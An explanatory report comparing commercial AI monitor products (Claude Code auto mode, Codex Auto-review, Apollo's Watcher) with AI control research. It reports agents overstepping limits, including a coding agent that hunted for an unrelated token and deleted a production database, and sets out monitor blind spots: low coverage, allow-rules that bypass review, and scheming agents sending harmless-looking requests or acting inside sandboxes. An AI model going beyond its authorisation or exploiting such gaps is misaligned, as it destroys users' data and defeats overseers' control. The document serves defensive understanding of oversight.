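# Commercial AI products that supervise other AI agents, compared with what AI control research assumes

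## What are monitor-agent products, and what is AI control research?

A monitor-agent product is commercial software whose main part is an AI model that watches another AI model and blocks or reports actions that look risky. Anthropic and OpenAI include such monitors in their programming tools, Microsoft announced its own in October 2026, and several smaller security firms sell them separately. AI control is a field of research on whether safety measures, including monitors, still work when the watched model is trying to defeat them. Because both involve one model supervising another, a product's test results can be mistaken for an answer to the researchers' question.

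### One command, two models

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a programmer asks a coding assistant to "clean up old branches". Anthropic adapted the example from its internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, and others are on a server that the whole team uses. The assistant lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a second model has to judge whether the request covers it. Anthropic says the request does not cover the deletion, because the wording was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local copies.

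The assistant here is an *agent*, an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. Each action it asks its software to carry out is a *tool call*, so the listing and the deletion are separate tool calls. The second model is the *monitor*, which may be a different model or a second run of the same one. The deletion is an *overeager action* because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The same command could also result from a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions someone planted in a web page or file to redirect any agent that reads it.

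A *blocking monitor*, like the one in this case, judges an action before it runs and can stop it. An *after-the-fact monitor* reviews the record of the session minutes or days later. It could alert the team, who might recover the branches from somebody's copy, but only after the deletion had happened. However, it can use the whole session as evidence, and the agent never has to wait for it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring is only as effective as the interventions it reliably and promptly triggers, such as human review, restricted access or a rollback.

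A company could also avoid the question of judgement by using a *sandbox*, a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and commands an agent can reach. An agent with no route to the team's server cannot delete anything there, however it interprets the request, but it cannot do legitimate work there either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risk, rates sandboxing as an effective way to limit harm but notes that it does not suit every application in which an agent must act directly in the world. Anthropic's engineers add that sandboxes are a burden to maintain, because every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

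### Why a person does not make the decision

The programmer is the obvious person to judge whether they meant the shared branches. Claude Code originally worked this way, asking for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day from such prompts, and people who approve that many commands stop reading them closely. Longer tasks make this worse. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. Anthropic sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in describing the problem this way. But Bengio and colleagues, who have no product to sell, similarly argue that some decisions come too fast for people and that people tend to trust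 automated systems more than they should.

Big organisations face the problem on a much larger scale. *Microsoft Leads Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Agent Management* (Quickenden, 2026) relays a forecast from the research and advisory firm Gartner that an average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents in use by the end of 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. One forecast is weak evidence for so large a rise, but even 1,500 agents would be too many for a human to approve every action.

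An agent that acts on a bad guess can do severe damage. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, lost its production database and the backups on 24 April 2026. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a place for testing changes before they go live) when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would give it access, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Thirty hours later the founder was still working to restore service. Anthropic gives a similar example of an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In a sequence like the one at PocketOS, a blocking monitor could step in at the search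 or at the deletion.

### The market for "guardian agents"

Companies now buy these products under the name "guardian agents", which Gartner coined. In *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (June 2025), Gartner forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Avivah Litan, the analyst behind much of this work, explained that "humans cannot keep up" with the errors and malicious activity of agents that communicate at machine speed.

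The same announcement divides guardian agents by use. "Reviewers" check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. "Monitors" track what agents do so that a person or another AI can follow up, which corresponds to after-the-fact monitoring. "Protectors" adjust or block actions and permissions during operation, so they are blocking monitors. A product that Gartner would call a monitor may therefore be unable to stop an agent's actions.

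Gartner followed with its first market guide for the category on 25 February 2026, which the security vendor Orchid Security summarised in an article for The Hacker News. The guide requires features in three areas: a record of what each agent does, continuing checks that agents remain secure and compliant, and inspection and enforcement while agents run. It describes deployments at the time as "mainly prototypes or pilots". This was soon out of date for one part of the market, because Anthropic switched on a monitor by default for a large share of its customers less than six months later.

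Litan put current spending on guardian agents at under 1% of companies' agentic AI budgets when IT Brew covered the guide, with 5 to 7% expected by 2028. If budgets and market share are roughly comparable, that share would have to grow more than tenfold in about four years to reach even the low end of the 2030 forecast. That figure is tentative for two reasons. The category is much wider than monitor-agent products, since it includes content reviewers, tools that manage agents' identities and some fixed-rule checks with no AI model. The 2025 forecast also came with little evidence on adoption, only a webinar poll of 147 technology leaders, of whom 28% had deployed any agents.

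The guide also predicts that, through 2028, at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, including oversharing of information and "misguided AI behavior", rather than from malicious attacks. The branch deletion would fall within that 80%. This prediction gives a clearer idea of what buyers expect these products to catch. Polygraf AI, a vendor, quotes it in support of its own product.

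Gartner also tells buyers that guardian agents need supervision themselves. A guardian agent may have the power to block work and change permissions across a whole company, so a fault in it can do as much damage as a fault in the agents it supervises. In its market guide, Gartner calls for real-time monitoring of guardian agents and for "immutable, timestamped logs", which nobody, including the guardian agent, can alter afterwards. An investigator can use such a log to establish whether the monitor saw the deletion and what it decided. The analysts warn that without independent safeguards like these, supervisory agents "could inadvertently introduce new errors". This advice covers supervisors that malfunction but does not address the possibility that a supervisor might favour the agent it supervises.

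### Who sells them

Some monitors come from the company that makes the agent. Anthropic's auto mode replaces the human approver in Claude Code with a Claude model. It became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI offers a similar feature, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. A maker can build the monitor into the agent and deliver it to every user at once. During one long session inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent's attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units. The agent had also queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors' worth of AI training. The drawbacks are that one company supplies both the agent and its supervisor, and that the monitor can't supervise other companies' agents.

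**Independent monitoring firms** sell supervision for agents that other companies built. Gartner lists one such firm, NeuralTrust, among "Agent Risk and Security Specialists", and TechIntelPro's *NeuralTrust Named in Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) presents the listing as proof of the need for independent oversight. Gartner does favour independence in its guide. It expects enterprises to require a layer of guardian agents that works across clouds and platforms, reasoning that no single provider can follow an agent that calls tools and delegates tasks elsewhere. The weak point is *coverage*, the share of an agent's actions that the monitor sees. Orchid Security concedes that gateways, products that sit between agents and the systems they use, see nothing if teams route their agents around them.

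Sellers of **enterprise security and governance platforms** offer the monitor as one part of a larger system that already manages a company's staff accounts, devices and data. Microsoft set out its version in October 2026. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, borrows the idea of the insider threat, an employee whose legitimate access makes them dangerous. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reported that the new features assess each agent's risk and can stop it from making changes, require a human to step in, or shut it down. Microsoft calls its monitoring tool "Guardian Agents", a term it took from Gartner, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026). Smaller firms also sell products in this category. Astrix manages the identities and access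 rights of agents, and Mogilevsky (2026), in *Astrix Named in the Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, places it in the guide's "Agent Identity" category.

The distinction between independent firms and platforms may not last. Litan told IT Brew that the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Check Point were buying AI security vendors that were moving into guardian agents.

### What AI control research asks

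Fadilpašić's (2026) report on Microsoft's launch, *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, has a headline that comes close to the starting premise of AI control research. An AI system is *misaligned* if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Much safety research tries to prevent misalignment. Control researchers assume that prevention may have failed, and study how people could still use the system without disaster. Bengio and colleagues describe the work as managing potentially misaligned systems, partly by making safeguards harder to undermine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the problem as how to control systems that are potentially very powerful and "may actively undermine attempts to control them".

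In the case of the branches, a product has to work out whether the programmer's words covered the deletion. A control researcher would assume that the model has a goal of its own that the deletion serves, that it hides this goal (called *scheming*), and that it chooses each step knowing that a monitor will read it. The product and the researcher can still use the same equipment. *LLM Wardens* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that control research also commonly uses a second AI system to watch the first for misaligned actions.

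Control research also sets a higher standard of proof. It aims for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Bengio and colleagues called the field "nascent" in February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by October developers were applying control techniques to running agents, but nobody had yet demonstrated a safety case that relied on them.

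### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A monitor's *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Its *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 100 of them dangerous. If the monitor stops 90 of the dangerous calls and lets 10 run, its miss rate is 10%. If it also stops 99 of the 9,900 harmless calls, its false-alarm rate is 1%.

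Even at that 1% rate, more than half of the monitor's 189 interventions are mistakes, because harmless calls far outnumber harmful ones. A user who keeps getting blocked by mistake has a good reason to switch the monitor off. The maker can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold for blocking, but the monitor will then usually miss more harmful calls.

Neither rate accounts for coverage. If the monitor cannot see 50 of the 100 dangerous calls, it will stop about 45 of the other 50, and about 55 will go through. A test on the calls it does see would still show a miss rate of 10%.

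Both rates are also averages over a particular set of actions. If the dangerous calls are accidents and the test set resembles them, a 10% miss rate is a fair estimate of the share of accidents that will get through. But an agent trying to get past the monitor would not pick its actions at random from that set. If all ten misses in the example were of one kind, an agent that took only actions of that kind might get through every time.

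## How do the products decide what to block?

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and having a capable model judge every one would be slow and expensive. The makers of monitors therefore use a cheaper method to let most actions through, and have the capable model judge the rest. Anthropic's auto mode uses a list of safe actions, OpenAI's Auto-review relies on a sandbox, and Watcher, from the British AI safety company Apollo Research, uses fixed rules and a small model. The choice of method determines which actions the monitor judges, so it limits what the monitor can catch.

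### Auto mode: which actions reach the monitor

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March as a preview for Team customers, and the company opened it to every Claude Code user in July. In the design that Anthropic described in March, an action passes through up to three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do commands that the user has approved in advance.
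2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the programmer can inspect them later through version control, the system that keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else goes to the monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, calls to outside services and file operations beyond the project folder.

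Listing the old branches changes nothing, so that step should run without review. Deleting them takes a shell command that alters a shared server, so it goes to the monitor unless the user has already written a rule that allows it.

Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one rule allowing shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% let the agent run a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the monitor.

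The user's narrow rules stay in force, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a rule can still let a destructive command through without the monitor seeing it. A setting that is off by default sends almost every shell command to the monitor, which delays each one. Anyone testing auto mode should check this setting first, because with it off they are testing the user's rules and the monitor together.

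The current documentation adds some special cases. The monitor reviews writes to sensitive places, such as shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings, even if a rule permits them. When Claude Code recognises a command that would delete something vital, such as the user's home directory, it asks the user instead of the monitor. In a terminal session, it refuses the command if the user does not answer within two minutes. In the optional Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes tool calls. Anthropic says the monitor reviews this program once before it runs and does not review the individual calls inside it.

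### Two passes by the same model

The monitor first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the monitor gets the same material again with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Because only the final instruction changes, the second pass can reuse most of the computation from the first.

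On a sample of real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second pass cut that to 0.4%. The second pass reviews only the actions that the first one flagged, and can only release them, so it cannot lower the share of harmful actions that get through. In Anthropic's tests, it raised that share somewhat.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did these reviews in March, and Claude Sonnet 5 is now the default. Anthropic has also begun moving the reviews to its own servers, where the check is part of the session's ordinary requests to the model. The documentation names Sonnet 5 as the model for review requests that Claude Code itself sends, but does not name the model that produces the server's verdicts. The documentation also says that if the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code does not run that action.

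### What the monitor reads

In the March design, the monitor read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose because it could lead the monitor to a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removed the results of tool calls because files and web pages are where an attacker would plant a prompt injection.

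The engineers illustrate this with a file that tells the agent to send the project's stored secrets to a web address. If the agent obeys, the monitor can block the action without having seen the file, because nothing the user said called for sending secrets to an outside address.

The monitor cannot trace where the agent got its information. For example, if a user asks an agent to cancel a computing job and the agent tries to cancel one called "abc123", the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against prompt injections.

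The company also tried other combinations of inputs on its set of 52 real overeager actions. The monitor performed worse when it was also shown the agent's prose and the tool results. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it was shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With so few actions in the set, small differences between versions would not mean much.

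Anthropic has since added the project's standing instructions, which users keep in a file called CLAUDE.md, to the monitor's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor, so the agent has no opportunity to slant it. Anthropic announced this check in August 2026, together with rules on where an agent may send confidential data and a check on whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

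When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the monitor can still mistake a public code repository for a private one, because it treats a repository as private unless the name and host, or something else it reads, indicate otherwise. The agent can't fix this by looking up whether the repository is public, because the monitor reads the agent's command but not the output.

Separately, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds something that looks like a prompt injection, it adds a warning telling the agent to treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and make it take an action that looks acceptable to a monitor that never read the attacker's text.

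### How the monitor weighs the user's words

Anthropic gives the monitor a long set of written rules. Some explain how to work out what an action really does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor has to judge the contents of the script. It also has to treat a chain of commands as a single action. Other rules explain what counts as permission. A request authorises what the user asked for, and anything else the agent chooses to add is unauthorised until the user approves it. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

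Rules about particular kinds of action have a fixed order of precedence:

- A **hard block** applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. Anthropic listed hard blocks among its recent additions in August. A user who really wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- A **soft block** covers destructive actions that a user might legitimately want, such as a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.
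- An **exception** lifts a soft block for a routine case that the company or the user has listed.
- **Explicit intent** also lifts a soft block, if the user's message describes the exact action the agent is about to take.

So a request to tidy the repository does not permit a force-push, but a request to force-push a named branch does. The programmer with the old branches would probably have to name the ones to delete from the server. An approval normally covers one action, so the monitor would block the next batch too.

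Users can also impose restrictions in conversation. If a programmer writes "don't push", the monitor blocks the agent from uploading code until the programmer lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. The monitor finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

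The default rules change over time. In March they blocked uploading code directly to a project's main branch, but the current rules allow it in the repository where the agent is working. The March test results therefore come from a monitor with different rules and a different model from today's.

### Subagents, and what happens after a block

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The first agent's instructions then appear where the user's message would normally be, which is a problem for a monitor that relies on the user's words. If the first agent told a subagent to delete forty branches from the server, the monitor watching the subagent would see what looks like an explicit request from the user to delete them.

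When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, Anthropic's monitor judges the task before the subagent starts, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's idea. The monitor then reviews the subagent's actions as they happen, under the same rules as in the main session. When the subagent finishes, the monitor checks its work and final report, because a prompt injection may have hijacked the subagent partway through. If the monitor finds a problem at this stage, the delegating agent still receives the report, but with a warning attached, so the protection depends on how that agent responds. Anthropic has also extended the monitor to messages between agents.

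The session continues after an action is blocked. The agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule that applied. Anthropic said in March that the agent is also told to find a safer route and not to work around the block. As a result, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm.

After blocking three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change these limits. Anthropic introduced them as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

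In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This is convenient for a company whose overnight job hits a badly configured rule, but it removes a safeguard from runs that nobody is watching. Because the agent can keep trying, safety depends on the monitor being right every time.

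These details now affect many more people. When Anthropic announced the October expansion to most Claude apps, it promised to email enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations set up to handle US health records. On some websites, Anthropic still requires Claude's browser extension to get the user's approval for every action.

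### Auto-review: a monitor at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI first limits Codex with a sandbox. According to the company's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a user's own machine, the operating system restricts what it can touch, typically to the current project folder, and network access is off by default. Codex can work freely within these limits but must ask for approval to go beyond them.

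With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, judges each request. The sandbox stays the same. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that trigger a review, including shell commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and a browser's first visit to a new site. Deleting branches from the team's server would trigger a review because the agent needs the network to reach the server. When Codex operates other applications on the user's computer, it still asks the user for access to each one.

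Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that they use a separate agent to review actions because training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the proposed action should run. In April the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, but this may have changed because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August.

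OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's monitor does. It gets a shortened record of the session, with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. OpenAI withholds the hidden reasoning that the agent produces before it acts. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

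### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The other 720 need to go outside it, and the reviewer approves 713 and denies 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent continues by a safer route. After the other 3, it stops and asks the user.

The user now faces 3 interruptions, where manual approval would have required 720. This 240-fold reduction is in line with the company's general estimate of about 200-fold.

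The monitor checks 720 out of 10,000 actions, or 7.2%, before they run. Of the two safeguards, only the sandbox applies to the other 92.8%. If the agent overwrites the wrong file in a folder it may write to, no model judges that action first. The monitor may find the mistake in the session record when the agent next asks to leave the sandbox, but by then the file has changed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may act inside the sandbox in ways the monitor never sees.

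Coverage of 7.2% can be enough if the sandbox contains nothing that the agent could seriously damage, since actions there wouldn't need monitoring. A buyer therefore needs to know how much harm the agent could do without leaving the sandbox. That depends on how the buyer has set up the sandbox, and the reviewer's miss rate doesn't measure it.

Coverage can also fall without anyone noticing. Suppose a team, tired of waiting for reviews, writes a rule that lets half of the 720 actions run outside the sandbox without asking. Coverage would drop to 3.6%, because the reviewer would judge only 360 actions and the other 360 would run with neither the sandbox nor the reviewer. Yet the system would look healthier, because users would see fewer interruptions and the reviewer might still approve 99% of requests.

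This has already happened on a smaller scale. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI advises customers to write narrow rules and, if too many routine actions need review, to give the sandbox access to specific extra folders.

The snapshot comes from one company, and OpenAI says the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is configured. Anthropic describes the order of auto mode's tiers but doesn't give a similar count, so the two products' coverage can't be compared directly. Auto mode's monitor probably judges a larger share of actions, because it considers most shell commands whether or not they leave a sandbox. Claude Code users can also turn on a sandbox, which works independently of auto mode.

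### Watcher: rules, a cheap model and a stronger one

Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitor for agents that other companies make. The company's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI among the supported agents. Watcher has no sandbox of its own, so it needs another way to reduce the number of actions that an expensive model has to judge.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes three steps. First, fixed rules approve actions that only read information and refuse those that match a forbidden pattern. These rules settle 55% of actions in Apollo's own traffic. A small, fast model then checks the rest and passes the doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model for a final decision. In the standard configuration, the small model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger one is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

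Out of 10,000 actions, rules would settle 5,500, the small model would clear about 3,900, and the stronger model would judge the remaining 600 or so. Apollo reports that Watcher blocks fewer than 1 action in 1,000 in everyday use, so it would block fewer than 10 of those 600.

That 6% is close to Auto-review's 7.2%, but the two products treat the remaining actions differently. In Codex, they run inside a sandbox with no model supervising them. In Watcher, a small model checks nearly half of all actions, but any action it wrongly clears runs with whatever access the agent has. The small model is therefore the weak point for misses, like the first pass in auto mode, so Apollo chose one that leans towards escalating.

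Watcher's models give each action a score from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. An action can score highly because of what it does, such as exposing a database, or because it suggests that the agent is no longer following the user's wishes. An agent that gives itself administrator rights for no reason has not broken anything yet, but Apollo wants the monitor to count the harm that will probably follow.

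Apollo's guidance sorts the scores into bands:

| Score | Recommended treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Never block | Installing a common software package that the task did not mention |
| 4–6 | Block only under strict settings | Reading a file of passwords with no need to |
| 7–8 | Block even under permissive settings | Rewriting the history of a branch that teammates are using |
| 9–10 | Always block | Destroying production data that nobody can recover |

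The standard configuration uses a threshold of 6 for both models. Apollo rates damage to shared resources at 6 if the team can mostly recover from it, and at 8 if it is major and recovery is uncertain. Deleting a team's old branches would probably rate between 6 and 8, so Watcher should block it under the standard settings. A customer who raised the threshold to 8 might let it through.

Apollo estimates that all this checking adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time it takes. A cheaper configuration cuts the extra cost to 1–3% but adds more delay.

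When an action crosses the threshold, Apollo Research's Watcher can refuse it and tell the agent why, or ask the developer to decide. Apollo describes separate settings for each kind of tool, so a company might refuse dangerous shell commands outright and send borderline ones to a person.

Watcher also has "trailing monitors", which periodically read a stretch of a session in the background while it is under way and score it for problems such as exposed passwords or insecure code. They can also catch an agent that has drifted off its task or announced that it has finished without checking its work, which no single tool call would reveal. If the scores are high enough, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the agent's instructions. Apollo says that agents generally follow these suggestions, though less reliably when they have already committed to the wrong approach.

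A companion tool, which Apollo has called both Analyzer and Analyze, monitors agents after the fact. It shows a security team sessions from across the company, with their scores and explanations, and can send an alert when it flags one. For example, it could show that agents in several teams keep attempting the same kind of deletion.

### Should a monitor read the agent's explanations?

The three makers disagree about whether the monitor should see the agent's messages. Anthropic removes them because they might mislead the monitor, while OpenAI includes the visible ones. Apollo found in tests that removing the messages made its monitor worse. Removing tool outputs made it only slightly worse and saved a lot of time and money, because outputs make up most of the text in a session. Apollo calls showing everything except tool outputs a reasonable compromise.

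Apollo's result appears to contradict Anthropic's, but the two companies ran different comparisons. Anthropic reports the effect of adding messages and tool results together, so the tool results may have caused the harm. Apollo removed each separately. The test material also differed. Anthropic used real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, and Apollo used real sessions into which it had inserted harmful actions.

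The value of an agent's messages to a monitor probably depends on why the agent wrote them. A candid note such as "I can't find the right login, so I'll look for another one" is useful evidence, but a message written to win approval can mislead the monitor. Apollo's finding is therefore a good reason to include messages when the main worry is mistakes. It is a weaker reason when the agent may know that a monitor will read them, which is the case control researchers focus on.

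### Who controls the settings in a company

All three products let a company adapt the monitor to its own systems, because a monitor cannot tell a leak from a routine upload without information about which destinations belong to the company. By default, auto mode trusts only the folder where the agent is working and the servers already linked to that project. An administrator describes any other trusted systems in ordinary prose, much as they would to a new engineer.

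The products differ in how far an individual developer can weaken the company's rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, a developer can add exceptions that override the company's soft blocks. To forbid a command outright, administrators have to put it on a separate list, which Claude Code applies before it consults the monitor. Auto mode also ignores monitor settings stored inside a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions. In Codex, the company's policy takes precedence over the user's. Watcher lets an administrator lock a setting, let developers change it, or let them only add to it.

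OpenAI combines these parts in its own set-up. It requires staff to run Codex inside the sandbox (OpenAI, 2026). The company keeps lists of allowed and blocked websites, and Codex needs approval to reach unfamiliar ones. Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox. If security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent reads the logs, including the original request and the approval decisions, and reports to the security team. That agent is an after-the-fact monitor, and people make the final judgement about whether the activity was a mistake or something worse.

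The large enterprise platforms are harder to describe at this level. Bishop's report on Microsoft's October launch covers the ways the new features can respond to a risky agent. That leaves open which model assesses the risk, what it reads, and whether it finishes before the action runs. A buyer would need answers from Microsoft before comparing its monitor with these three:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Watcher |
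|---|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the monitor** | Anthropic, which also makes the agent | OpenAI, which also makes the agent | Apollo Research, for other companies' agents |
| **Which model runs it** | Claude Sonnet 5 by default; Anthropic does not name the model for server-side review | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026; possibly changed since | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Claude Opus 4.7, by default |
| **What it sees** | User's messages, project instructions and most tool calls, without the agent's prose or tool results, when Claude Code sends the request | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs | The action and session context; Apollo favours keeping the agent's messages and dropping tool outputs |
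| **When it acts** | Before most actions other than reading and editing within the project | Before an action that needs to leave the sandbox | Before actions that the rules do not settle, with further reviews during and after the session |
| **What follows a denial** | Agent looks for a safer route; after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total the user takes over, but unattended runs continue | Agent looks for a safer route or asks the user; 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the turn | Agent receives the reason and adjusts, or the developer decides |

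## Which threats are the products built for, and which does control research assume?

Before writing a monitor's rules, its maker has to decide which dangers the monitor should stop and where those dangers come from. Security engineers call this a *threat model*. Makers of monitor-agent products mostly plan for agents that make mistakes or that an outsider has hijacked, while control researchers plan for an agent that deliberately works against the people who run it.

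### Anthropic's four causes

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

1. Overeager behaviour: to finish the user's task, the agent might use a password it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way.
2. Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will reach. It might take a shared database for a test copy.
3. Prompt injection: planted instructions redirect the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
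4. A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Any of the four could explain the deletion of the old branches, and the command would be the same in each case. The agent might have known that the team shared the branches and assumed that the programmer wanted them gone anyway. It might have thought they belonged to the programmer alone. It might have followed an instruction in a project file, or it might have deleted the branches to serve a goal of its own.

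Anthropic tuned its monitor to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of both from testing its models internally. Overeager behaviour can be hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and the action looks like sensible problem-solving taken too far. Anthropic defends against prompt injection separately, by scanning tool results with a probe and keeping those results from the monitor. It wrote of misaligned models in March 2026 that "We don't currently see this in practice", though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

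Anthropic has since paid more attention to attacks. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Cat Wu of Anthropic, speaking at a conference in summer 2026, named prompt injection and data exfiltration (sending private data to outsiders) among the company's main concerns. Anthropic also strengthened the monitor after Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks, including some on safety-related threats. Anthropic used these attacks to find the monitor's weak points, but describes them as "more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted".

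### What the other makers plan for

OpenAI designed Auto-review to block actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaking secrets, deleting data, weakening security settings or running untrusted code. OpenAI also wants it to stop an agent that follows instructions from untrusted content against the user's wishes. But Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming".

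They give two reasons. A model hiding its intentions may send the reviewer a request that looks harmless, or it may act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer sees nothing. They recommend complementary methods, including *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They also list AI control techniques among the areas of active research that could improve their testing.

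Both reasons seem to apply to auto mode, which also judges individual actions and does not review all of them. Anthropic likewise calls chain-of-thought monitoring a complement to its approach, because a model's reasoning could reveal its intent even when its actions look harmless.

Apollo Research's threat model for Watcher is broader. It lists thirteen kinds of failure for the blocking monitor, including data exfiltration, deletions beyond the scope of the task, unauthorised payments, and starting subagents that the monitor does not supervise. Another is "oversight subversion", which covers tampering with monitoring and turning off logs. Apollo Research also asks the monitor to consider whether the agent is "aligned, drifting, adversarially misaligned, or hijacked", so Watcher's threat model includes all four of Anthropic's causes.

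That doesn't establish that Watcher would withstand a hostile agent. For its tests, Apollo inserts harmful actions into session records. These actions can be severe, but they cannot respond to the monitor as a live agent could.

Apollo also limits the blocking monitor to harm that is immediate and hard to undo. Once private data reaches the public internet, nobody can reliably get it back, so the monitor has to act first. Checking new code for security flaws can usually wait, as long as it happens before the team adopts the code. If an agent exaggerates its research results, a stronger model can catch this a few minutes later.

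The threat models of the big enterprise platforms are less clear. According to The Hacker News, Gartner defines guardian agents as helping to "ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries", a definition that would cover both careless and hostile agents. DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), a page from a security vendor, quotes Gartner as warning of "aberrant behavior and new cyberthreats". Gartner (2026) also counted prompt injection among four critical threats at its security conference in June. Microsoft's comparison of agents to insiders fits both a careless employee and a disloyal one. Buyers can't tell from these descriptions whether the monitor should still work if the agent is trying to evade it, so they have to ask.

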